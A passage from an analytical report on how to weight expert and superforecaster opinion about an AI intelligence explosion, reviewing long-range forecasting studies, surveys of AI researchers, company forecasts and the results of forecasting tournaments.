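Selecting a few people and ignoring the rest, the most extreme form of performance weighting, did much better. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that small, elite crowds outperformed larger ones. The 2017 experiment left out the superforecasters, so it could not show this effect. But the project picked about one person in fifty from a pool of thousands. The organiser of a 12-person panel has no such pool, and the panel's members may be nearly equal in skill, as DellaVigna and Pope's academics seem to have been.

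### Thousands of volunteers or a small technical panel

The tournament measured skill much more precisely than most of Cooke's studies could. A typical volunteer answered 48 questions in the first year. If the questions are independent, an average score over 48 questions has about half the random error of an average over 12.

In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams, generally the better forecasters, scored 1.44, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. A surprise like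 this has little effect on an average over 85 questions, but with ten seed questions it would make up a tenth of everyone's score.

The project chose superforecasters for their record in one year and scored them on the next year's questions. It therefore routinely tested its selections on new questions, without having to split a small set of seed questions and argue about how to divide it.

The seed questions in Cooke's panels match their target questions more closely than geopolitical questions match those about AI research. A superforecaster's record covers elections, treaties and border clashes, and it shows good general habits, such as starting from past frequencies and updating often. These habits may help with a question about AI research, but the tournament didn't test whether they make up for a lack of technical knowledge.

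Most of the tournament's questions had two possible outcomes, so they tested skill in assigning probabilities, whereas Cooke's seed questions test skill in giving ranges. Forecasting how fast AI will progress, or in what year something will happen, requires skill with ranges at least as much as skill with probabilities.

### Forecasts over 25 years

No question in the tournament's first two years stayed open for more than 418 days. Forecasts that look much further ahead are hard to find and hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that many old ones are too vague to tell whether they came true. The 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues is therefore unusually valuable, despite its small size.

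It uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to *Expert Political Judgment*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. He counted people as experts if the subject was central to their work, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

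The table gives Brier scores on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The scores in the "past frequency" column are misleadingly hard to beat because they use the frequency of change that occurred over the period as the forecast for every case, and nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject and period | Past frequency, known in hindsight | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
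| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts were better than non-experts at distinguishing countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The follow-up article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) finds that a decision-maker should have preferred the experts' forecasts whatever probability she required before acting, whether 10% or 60%.

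Experts were no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes. They gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of 37%, and non-experts gave them 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation is better understood scientifically than border change. Building a bomb requires known engineering steps that a specialist can follow, while nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes a province secede. An intelligence explosion resembles bomb-building in that chips, algorithms and experiments have technical constraints, but how companies and governments would respond to rapid progress may be as hard to predict as a secession.

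The evidence for the nuclear experts is weaker than the statistical result makes it look. Tetlock and colleagues compare average scores on 126 combinations of country, starting year and period, and find a difference that is very unlikely to arise by chance. But only ten of the 126 had a positive outcome, all of them from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts had about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all forecasts in the study were zero. A sceptic could say that the experts were lucky about three countries. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts also scored better when the analysis counted only those three as hard cases, and when it assumed that Iran had built a bomb.

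They also compared the plain average with a more elaborate method that allows for differences in information and uses the frequency of change as its starting point. With enough forecasts to combine, the elaborate method did best over 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better over 25. One explanation they offer is that specialised information becomes less useful over long periods, so that most of the remaining disagreement is noise. If so, methods that combine different pieces of information would help less with a distant target question.

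An organiser can check whether a forecaster's short-range and long-range probabilities are consistent without waiting for the outcomes. If the risk of an event is 10% in every five-year period, the risk over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave too little for the longer periods to be consistent with a constant risk. The nuclear experts came closest, although expertise made no statistically significant difference. Forecasters who expect the risk to change have good reason to depart from the formula, so the check is better used to prompt a second look than to set weights.

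Tetlock also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war, which like an intelligence explosion would be a single event with enormous consequences. The proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No attack came, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. We can't tell from the absence of a war which group judged the risk correctly, since 5% and 13% are both compatible with ten years of peace. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so giving one group more weight would make little difference on that question.

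## How opinion on an intelligence explosion is gathered now

The superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy over a year of scored forecasts. Most of the people whose opinions on an intelligence explosion reach policymakers either have no such record or have one that nobody has used to weight their opinions. They count because they are eminent or because they answered a survey that weights all respondents equally.

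### A paper with 22 signatures

Few expert panels could match the reputation of Chan and colleagues. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In September 2026 they argued that AI is on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that an intelligence explosion could follow. They want governments to consider making AI companies report how far they have automated their research, and to prepare ways to slow the process.

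The 22 signatories don't give a probability of an explosion or a distribution of dates, so a regulator who trusts all of them still has no number to use. Their signatures can't be treated as forecasts either, because someone who thinks an explosion is 10% likely could sign the same text as someone who thinks it is 80% likely.

The most dramatic figure in the paper, a tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half, comes from a short calculation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. The model is

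d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* is a constant times *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that *r*, the ratio λ/β, is above 1.

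Averaging the estimates for the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.

The result is very sensitive to λ. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, *r* would be about 1.1, which is within all three 90% intervals for *r*. Progress would still accelerate, but it would need about 33 doublings, instead of nine, to become ten times as fast. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months, all 33 would take about five years.

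The calculation also assumes that there are no other obstacles. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence on this, as the table shows.

| Possible obstacle | Evidence | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Estimates of *r* from past research | Whether *r* would stay the same after full automation |
| Experiments need computing power | Limited data, which suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs | Whether experiments must grow that way |
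| Training data run short | AI already learns from its own checked attempts in mathematics and coding | Whether this works where feedback is slow or costly |
| Some tasks resist automation | A theoretical model | Which tasks these are, and how much they would slow progress |
| Training runs take months | No direct evidence | Whether developers could avoid long runs |

Even the estimates of *r* are shaky. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on bigger computers. They use the number of published researchers as a measure of labour. On the other hand, they mostly leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run, so the true *r* could be higher.

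The firmest evidence is about how much AI already does. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures are self-reported and show automation rather than an explosion. The step from automation to an explosion depends mostly on the right-hand column of the table, where an author's reputation can't substitute for the missing data.

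### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to individual interviews and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came from conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier interviewees. Eleven worked or had worked for one of five frontier AI companies. Nine were academics, including five PhD students.

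Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Not all of them necessarily expected an intelligence explosion, since a person can think an event unlikely and still rank it among the worst risks because of its consequences. In 16 interviews, people doubted that technical constraints would allow explosive growth, although only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

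Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect obstacles that would require new breakthroughs. Each group had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections prove false, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. A PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that the companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers agreed that believers are more likely to take jobs there.

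The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each opinion, and Field and colleagues say they did not measure a consensus. The script included a mention of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an explosion in 2027, before the question about whether people expected one, which may have influenced some answers. Field and colleagues used Claude, an AI model made by one of the five companies, to sort people into positions for the charts that compare the groups.

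### Opposing positions on the same day

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, has changed its timelines several times. Around the start of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member who used to work at OpenAI, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

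Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues published the November update, which forecast automated researchers in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

These milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Revising forecasts is also good practice, and forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate in the IARPA tournament. But a regulator who adopted the group's forecast in January would have planned for a different decade from one who adopted it in November.

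The main reason for the latest change was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined set of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

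METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. An increase from 1 to 1.9 adds 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding 0.72 to 1 gives 1.72, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If the true figure were 1.1 instead of 1.9, the same calculation would give only 1.08.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A surprise that large is a reason to doubt the model and to check the measurement. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

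Other prominent people changed their minds too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A regulator should be careful about counting these forecasts as separate evidence, since people were reacting to the same report. If METR's estimate is wrong, many of the new forecasts are probably wrong too.

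On the day the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks that limit AI's effects. They consider AI transformative but expect people and organisations to change slowly, which they think will limit the pace more than AI's abilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet.

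Some of this is compatible with an intelligence explosion, since AI could improve very quickly inside a company's data centres while hospitals and courts took decades to change how they worked. But these critics also question whether AI's own progress would accelerate so sharply, as their doubts about open-ended research show.

Weighting by reputation doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides include eminent researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan as authors alongside Hinton and Bengio. The studies of citations and peer ratings give little reason to think that ranking eminent people more finely would help.

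### Inside knowledge and private interests

A regulator might instead give extra weight to people inside the AI companies, who see unreleased models and internal data. Outsiders are at a disadvantage. For example, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence, according to 凤凰网. Outsiders' disadvantage may grow, because half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to reserve for internal use the models that could speed up AI research.

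But the companies also need money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and manage investors' expectations. Investing looks more attractive to people who believe AI will soon transform research. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced an "internal goal" of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A goal like this can motivate staff and attract investors even if the company thinks it will probably miss the date.

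Experts' interests can favour either bold or cautious claims. Pachocki and Clark signed a paper that proposes more outside scrutiny of their own employers, which makes their concern more credible, but warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises it. Academics can lose standing by taking an intelligence explosion seriously. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario set in 2027, and Kapoor and colleagues have founded an organisation whose name includes the word "bottlenecks". Being wrong would be awkward for all of these people, though they may all be sincere.

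Anthropic's own forecast shows how hard it is to separate knowledge from self-interest. The company predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written from outside the company, defined "powerful AI" more precisely and gave it about a 6% chance by then. Anthropic knew more about its own models and also had more to gain from a bold forecast, so either could explain the disagreement. A regulator who added weight for knowledge and subtracted some for self-interest would be guessing both amounts. A long record of such forecasts would show whether company researchers are more accurate than outsiders, whatever their motives.

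### A survey that counts everyone equally

Equal weighting avoids having to judge anyone's motives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper two years later.

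The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about the future of AI would not be especially likely to take part. The team offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that this raised the response rate.

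Grace and colleagues found no sign of serious bias in who responded. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts and alarmists don't seem to have responded in large numbers. But this also means over 90% of the weight went to people who had not thought extensively about the question.

For each milestone, respondents gave three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers that is often used for waiting times, to each person's points. They then averaged all the distributions, which gives an equally weighted linear pool.

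A drawback of the fitted curves is that they all eventually reach 100%. If a respondent gives a milestone a 30% chance within 50 years but privately doubts that it will ever happen, the curve still treats it as certain to happen later. The team replaced explicit answers of "never" with 100 million years.

Even in this survey, the team discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the stated probabilities were lower for later dates. A milestone with a 40% chance of being reached by 2033 can't have only a 30% chance of being reached by 2043.

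Grace and colleagues also asked three questions about an intelligence explosion. All three assumed that AI had already reached "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI-driven research could make technological progress over ten times faster in less than five years? | About even (41–60%) |
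| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster within 2 years? | 20% |
| Will it be dramatically faster within 30 years? | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years? | 10% |
| Will it be vastly better within 30 years? | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously. That seems fair, though answers to the first question are hard to interpret. The question concerned an argument that progress "could" speed up, and people can accept such an argument without expecting a speed-up.

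A regulator also can't get the probability of an explosion by a particular date from these answers. Multiplying the median chance that high-level machine intelligence arrives by that date by the median chance of an explosion afterwards can give a figure that nobody believes. In the earlier example, the engineer's and economist's chances for automation average 50%, and their chances for an explosion after automation average 31.25%. Multiplying these averages gives 15.6%, although both experts put the overall chance at 10%.

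Starting from high-level machine intelligence also skips the most important period, because AI could automate AI research, and perhaps set off an explosion, well before machines could do every other task.

### Wording changes the dates by decades

Some respondents forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, while others forecast when this would be true of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. The table gives the year by which each survey's pooled forecast reached a 50% probability.

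| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people forecasting occupations first had to consider several specific jobs, including surgeon, and name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. The 2116 date also depends on the fitted curves, because half the respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years.

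A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. For every task, respondents put the 50% date 17 years away with the first version and 34 years away with the second. The team assigned the versions at random, so the wording caused the gap, apart from some sampling error.

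That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Comparisons between years are still useful because the wording stayed the same. But inviting more people would reduce only random error, not the effect of wording, so it would not make the dates themselves more reliable.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which puts the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported in *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). AI therefore reached the milestone at least 17 years before the date by which respondents gave it even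 odds.

An early arrival shows how quickly a survey can go out of date, but it doesn't prove that the forecast was badly calibrated, because half of all events should arrive before the median date. Respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, so AI has very probably reached both milestones already.

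Even as AI improved, the researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier, while the date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for automating every occupation moved 48. Opinions about distant milestones seem much less stable than opinions about near ones.

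### Inviting people is a way of weighting them

Equal weighting applies only to the people who answer a survey, so everyone else has a weight of zero. In the 2023 survey, the people with zero weight included company researchers who had not published at the six venues in 2022, and nearly all economists and professional forecasters.

As an invented example, suppose that one AI researcher in ten works for a frontier company. The company researchers give an intelligence explosion by some date a 40% chance on average, and the others give it 10%. A survey of the whole field would give an average of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 (44%) worked or had worked at frontier companies. With that mix, the same opinions would average about 23%. At a meeting where nine in ten guests came from the companies, the average would be 37%. All three averages give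 every answer equal weight, and they differ only because of who was asked.

Response rates can have the same effect. If the company researchers were twice as likely as other researchers to answer the survey of the whole field, they would make up 18% of the respondents, and the result would rise from 13% to about 15.5%.

In 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers from only two conferences, and in 2023 it added four more venues. The addition made little difference, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Where respondents had studied made more difference. In all three surveys, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than people with degrees from North America. A survey that invited more people from one region would therefore produce a different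 forecast date.

A poll from February 2026 shows much stronger selection. The organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety asked attendees for their forecasts, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction, was 5%.

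The difference reflects more than who was invited. Automating 90% of roles is easier than automating every task. The summit poll also came more than two years later. The survey's date had moved by 13 years in 14 months between 2022 and 2023, so the passage of time alone could explain the gap between 2047 and 2033. The question about extinction and disempowerment was not limited to AI and covered the rest of the century.

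Selection still likely explains part of the difference in risk estimates. People who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, and the organisers of a summit on the subject have little reason to invite them. The poll is useful for learning what AI safety leaders believe, but as an estimate of the risk, it gives equal weight to people who mostly attended because they already considered the risk serious.

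Newer surveys have asked other groups. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and specialists, 93% of whom had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years. These respondents may know a great deal about how governments would respond to an intelligence explosion, but whether one would happen is a different question.

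No newer survey of AI researchers appears to be as large as the one from 2023, although a smaller group regularly answers new questions for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A regulator who wants the opinion of thousands of researchers therefore has to rely on answers given before most of the automation reported by Anthropic.

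## How forecasters did on AI questions that have resolved

Nobody can score a forecast of an intelligence explosion yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have resolved. Two projects, a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity and a survey about AI progress in 2025, collected enough of these to compare groups of forecasters. Both also asked about the more distant future, so an analyst can check whether the forecasters who were right about the near future have different long-run views.

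### A tournament about threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Another Forecasting Research Institute post swaps the two numbers, but Williams reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so 80 can't be right.)

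The institute found its experts through advertisements, university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts were probably more worried about AI than people in their fields generally.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded persuasive explanations.

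Few participants changed their minds during the debates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6%, and the median superforecaster's as 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for other people's comments.

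### Superforecasters underestimated AI by more than experts did

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four tests of AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
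| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four tests. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the results aren't independent. Treated as a single observation, they are only about three times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

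In the summer of 2022, a language model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had commissioned forecasts of the same benchmarks, found in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the superforecasters had missed this result in the first stage. As a result, they gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% in 2024. The experts gave much higher forecasts, perhaps just because they had heard about Minerva in time. If so, part of their advantage came from following the news in their field, which a superforecaster could also do with enough effort.

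A few people had inside information. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one tournament participant said they had declined to forecast MMLU because they had known the unreleased GPT-4's score for months. An analyst can't assume that everyone with such information will decline to forecast. Questions about benchmark scores test foresight for most experts, but some employees of AI companies may do well on them only because they have already seen the results.

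Steinhardt ranked the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and last the forecasters he had paid through another site, Hypermind. The ranking is based on two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024, which was still in the future when he made the comparison, so he judged its participants by comparing their forecasts with newer ones on Metaculus.

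An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had no overall tendency to underestimate or overestimate AI progress.

### Nearly equal accuracy across all topics

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant.

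Domain experts and superforecasters had similar total scores, but the experts were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology because they expected faster technical progress in both. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. An analyst who wants weights for a question about AI should therefore be wary of a score that mixes the two subjects.

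Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of skill, since almost anyone can get them right by expecting more of the same. The participants did show some skill, though, because a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

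Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the 50th percentile of individuals to about the 84th. This improvement was more than five times the accuracy gap between the groups of forecasters. As with DellaVigna and Pope's academics, pooling forecasts helped much more than choosing which kind of forecaster to trust. But the median didn't beat the rule that extended current trends.

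### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The most important result for weighting opinions on an intelligence explosion is that the most accurate participants were neither consistently more nor less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

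A short formula shows what this does to performance weighting. When an analyst replaces equal weights with unequal ones, the average forecast changes by exactly

*ρ* × *v* × *s*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the experts' weights and their forecasts, *v* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the average weight, and *s* is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If the correlation is zero, the average doesn't move at all, however unequal the weights are.

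Suppose 100 people forecast a distant event and their probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An analyst gives the most accurate quarter equal weight and everyone else none, which makes *v* about 1.73. A correlation of 0.02 between weight and forecast would then move the average by 0.7 points, while a correlation of 0.5 would move it by 17 points.

In a small panel, weighting can change the average a lot even if accuracy and beliefs are unrelated. With 12 experts, a correlation of 0.3 between the two, in either direction, is normal by chance. If two experts receive all the weight, as in the Great Lakes study, *v* is about 2.24 and the average typically moves by 13 or 14 points, with up and down equally likely. A regulator seeing this might think the better forecasters had revealed something about the risk, when the weights had only added noise.

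In this tournament, superforecasters' overall record was no better than the experts', and across the whole group, forecasters with better records didn't tend to be less worried about AI risk. The institute's result therefore also weakens the common argument that estimates of AI risk should be low because superforecasters have the best records and are less worried.

If an analyst had used only the four AI results as seed questions, performance weighting would have given the domain experts more weight. This would have raised the estimated probability of extinction caused by AI, because the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. But this compares only two groups, and they differed in many ways besides accuracy, including how the institute had recruited them.

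The institute also scored people on how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. People who scored well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, so weighting by this score would have lowered the estimates. It is not yet known whether the score identifies accurate forecasters. It may just favour people with typical opinions. In the published paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

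### Could 38 questions have revealed a relation?

A correlation near zero could mean that short-run skill is unrelated to long-run beliefs, but the test was also fairly weak and could have missed a relation. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and long-run beliefs is 0.3, but skill explains only a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck explains the rest. The correlation between scores and beliefs would then be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. The dropout rates imply that about 111 people finished the tournament. With that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the institute would have detected the relation only about a third of the time.

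A correlation of that size could still matter. In the example with 100 forecasters, a correlation of 0.15 would move the average by about five points.

Mixing subjects weakened the test further. If accuracy on AI questions correlates with particular beliefs about AI risk, forecasts about hydrogen and bioweapons would mostly add noise. A better test would correlate beliefs about AI with accuracy on AI questions alone, but four closely related benchmarks are too few for that.

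More questions of the same kind might not have helped much. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If both sides expect similar results in 2024, those results can't show which side forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to look for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most. It reported that the concerned side gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and the sceptical side gave 0.12%.

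The groups disagreed on at least one of the tournament's unresolved questions. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, it would count heavily against the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, it would barely distinguish the groups because both thought that outcome likely.

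### A survey about AI progress in 2025

The AI Digest survey had a narrower subject. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would do that year on benchmarks related to AI research and what effects it would have outside the laboratory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

Most respondents had heard about the survey on social media or through a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than the date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

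Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value, and over a third did. The table includes RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 means matching a strong human solution.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
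| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

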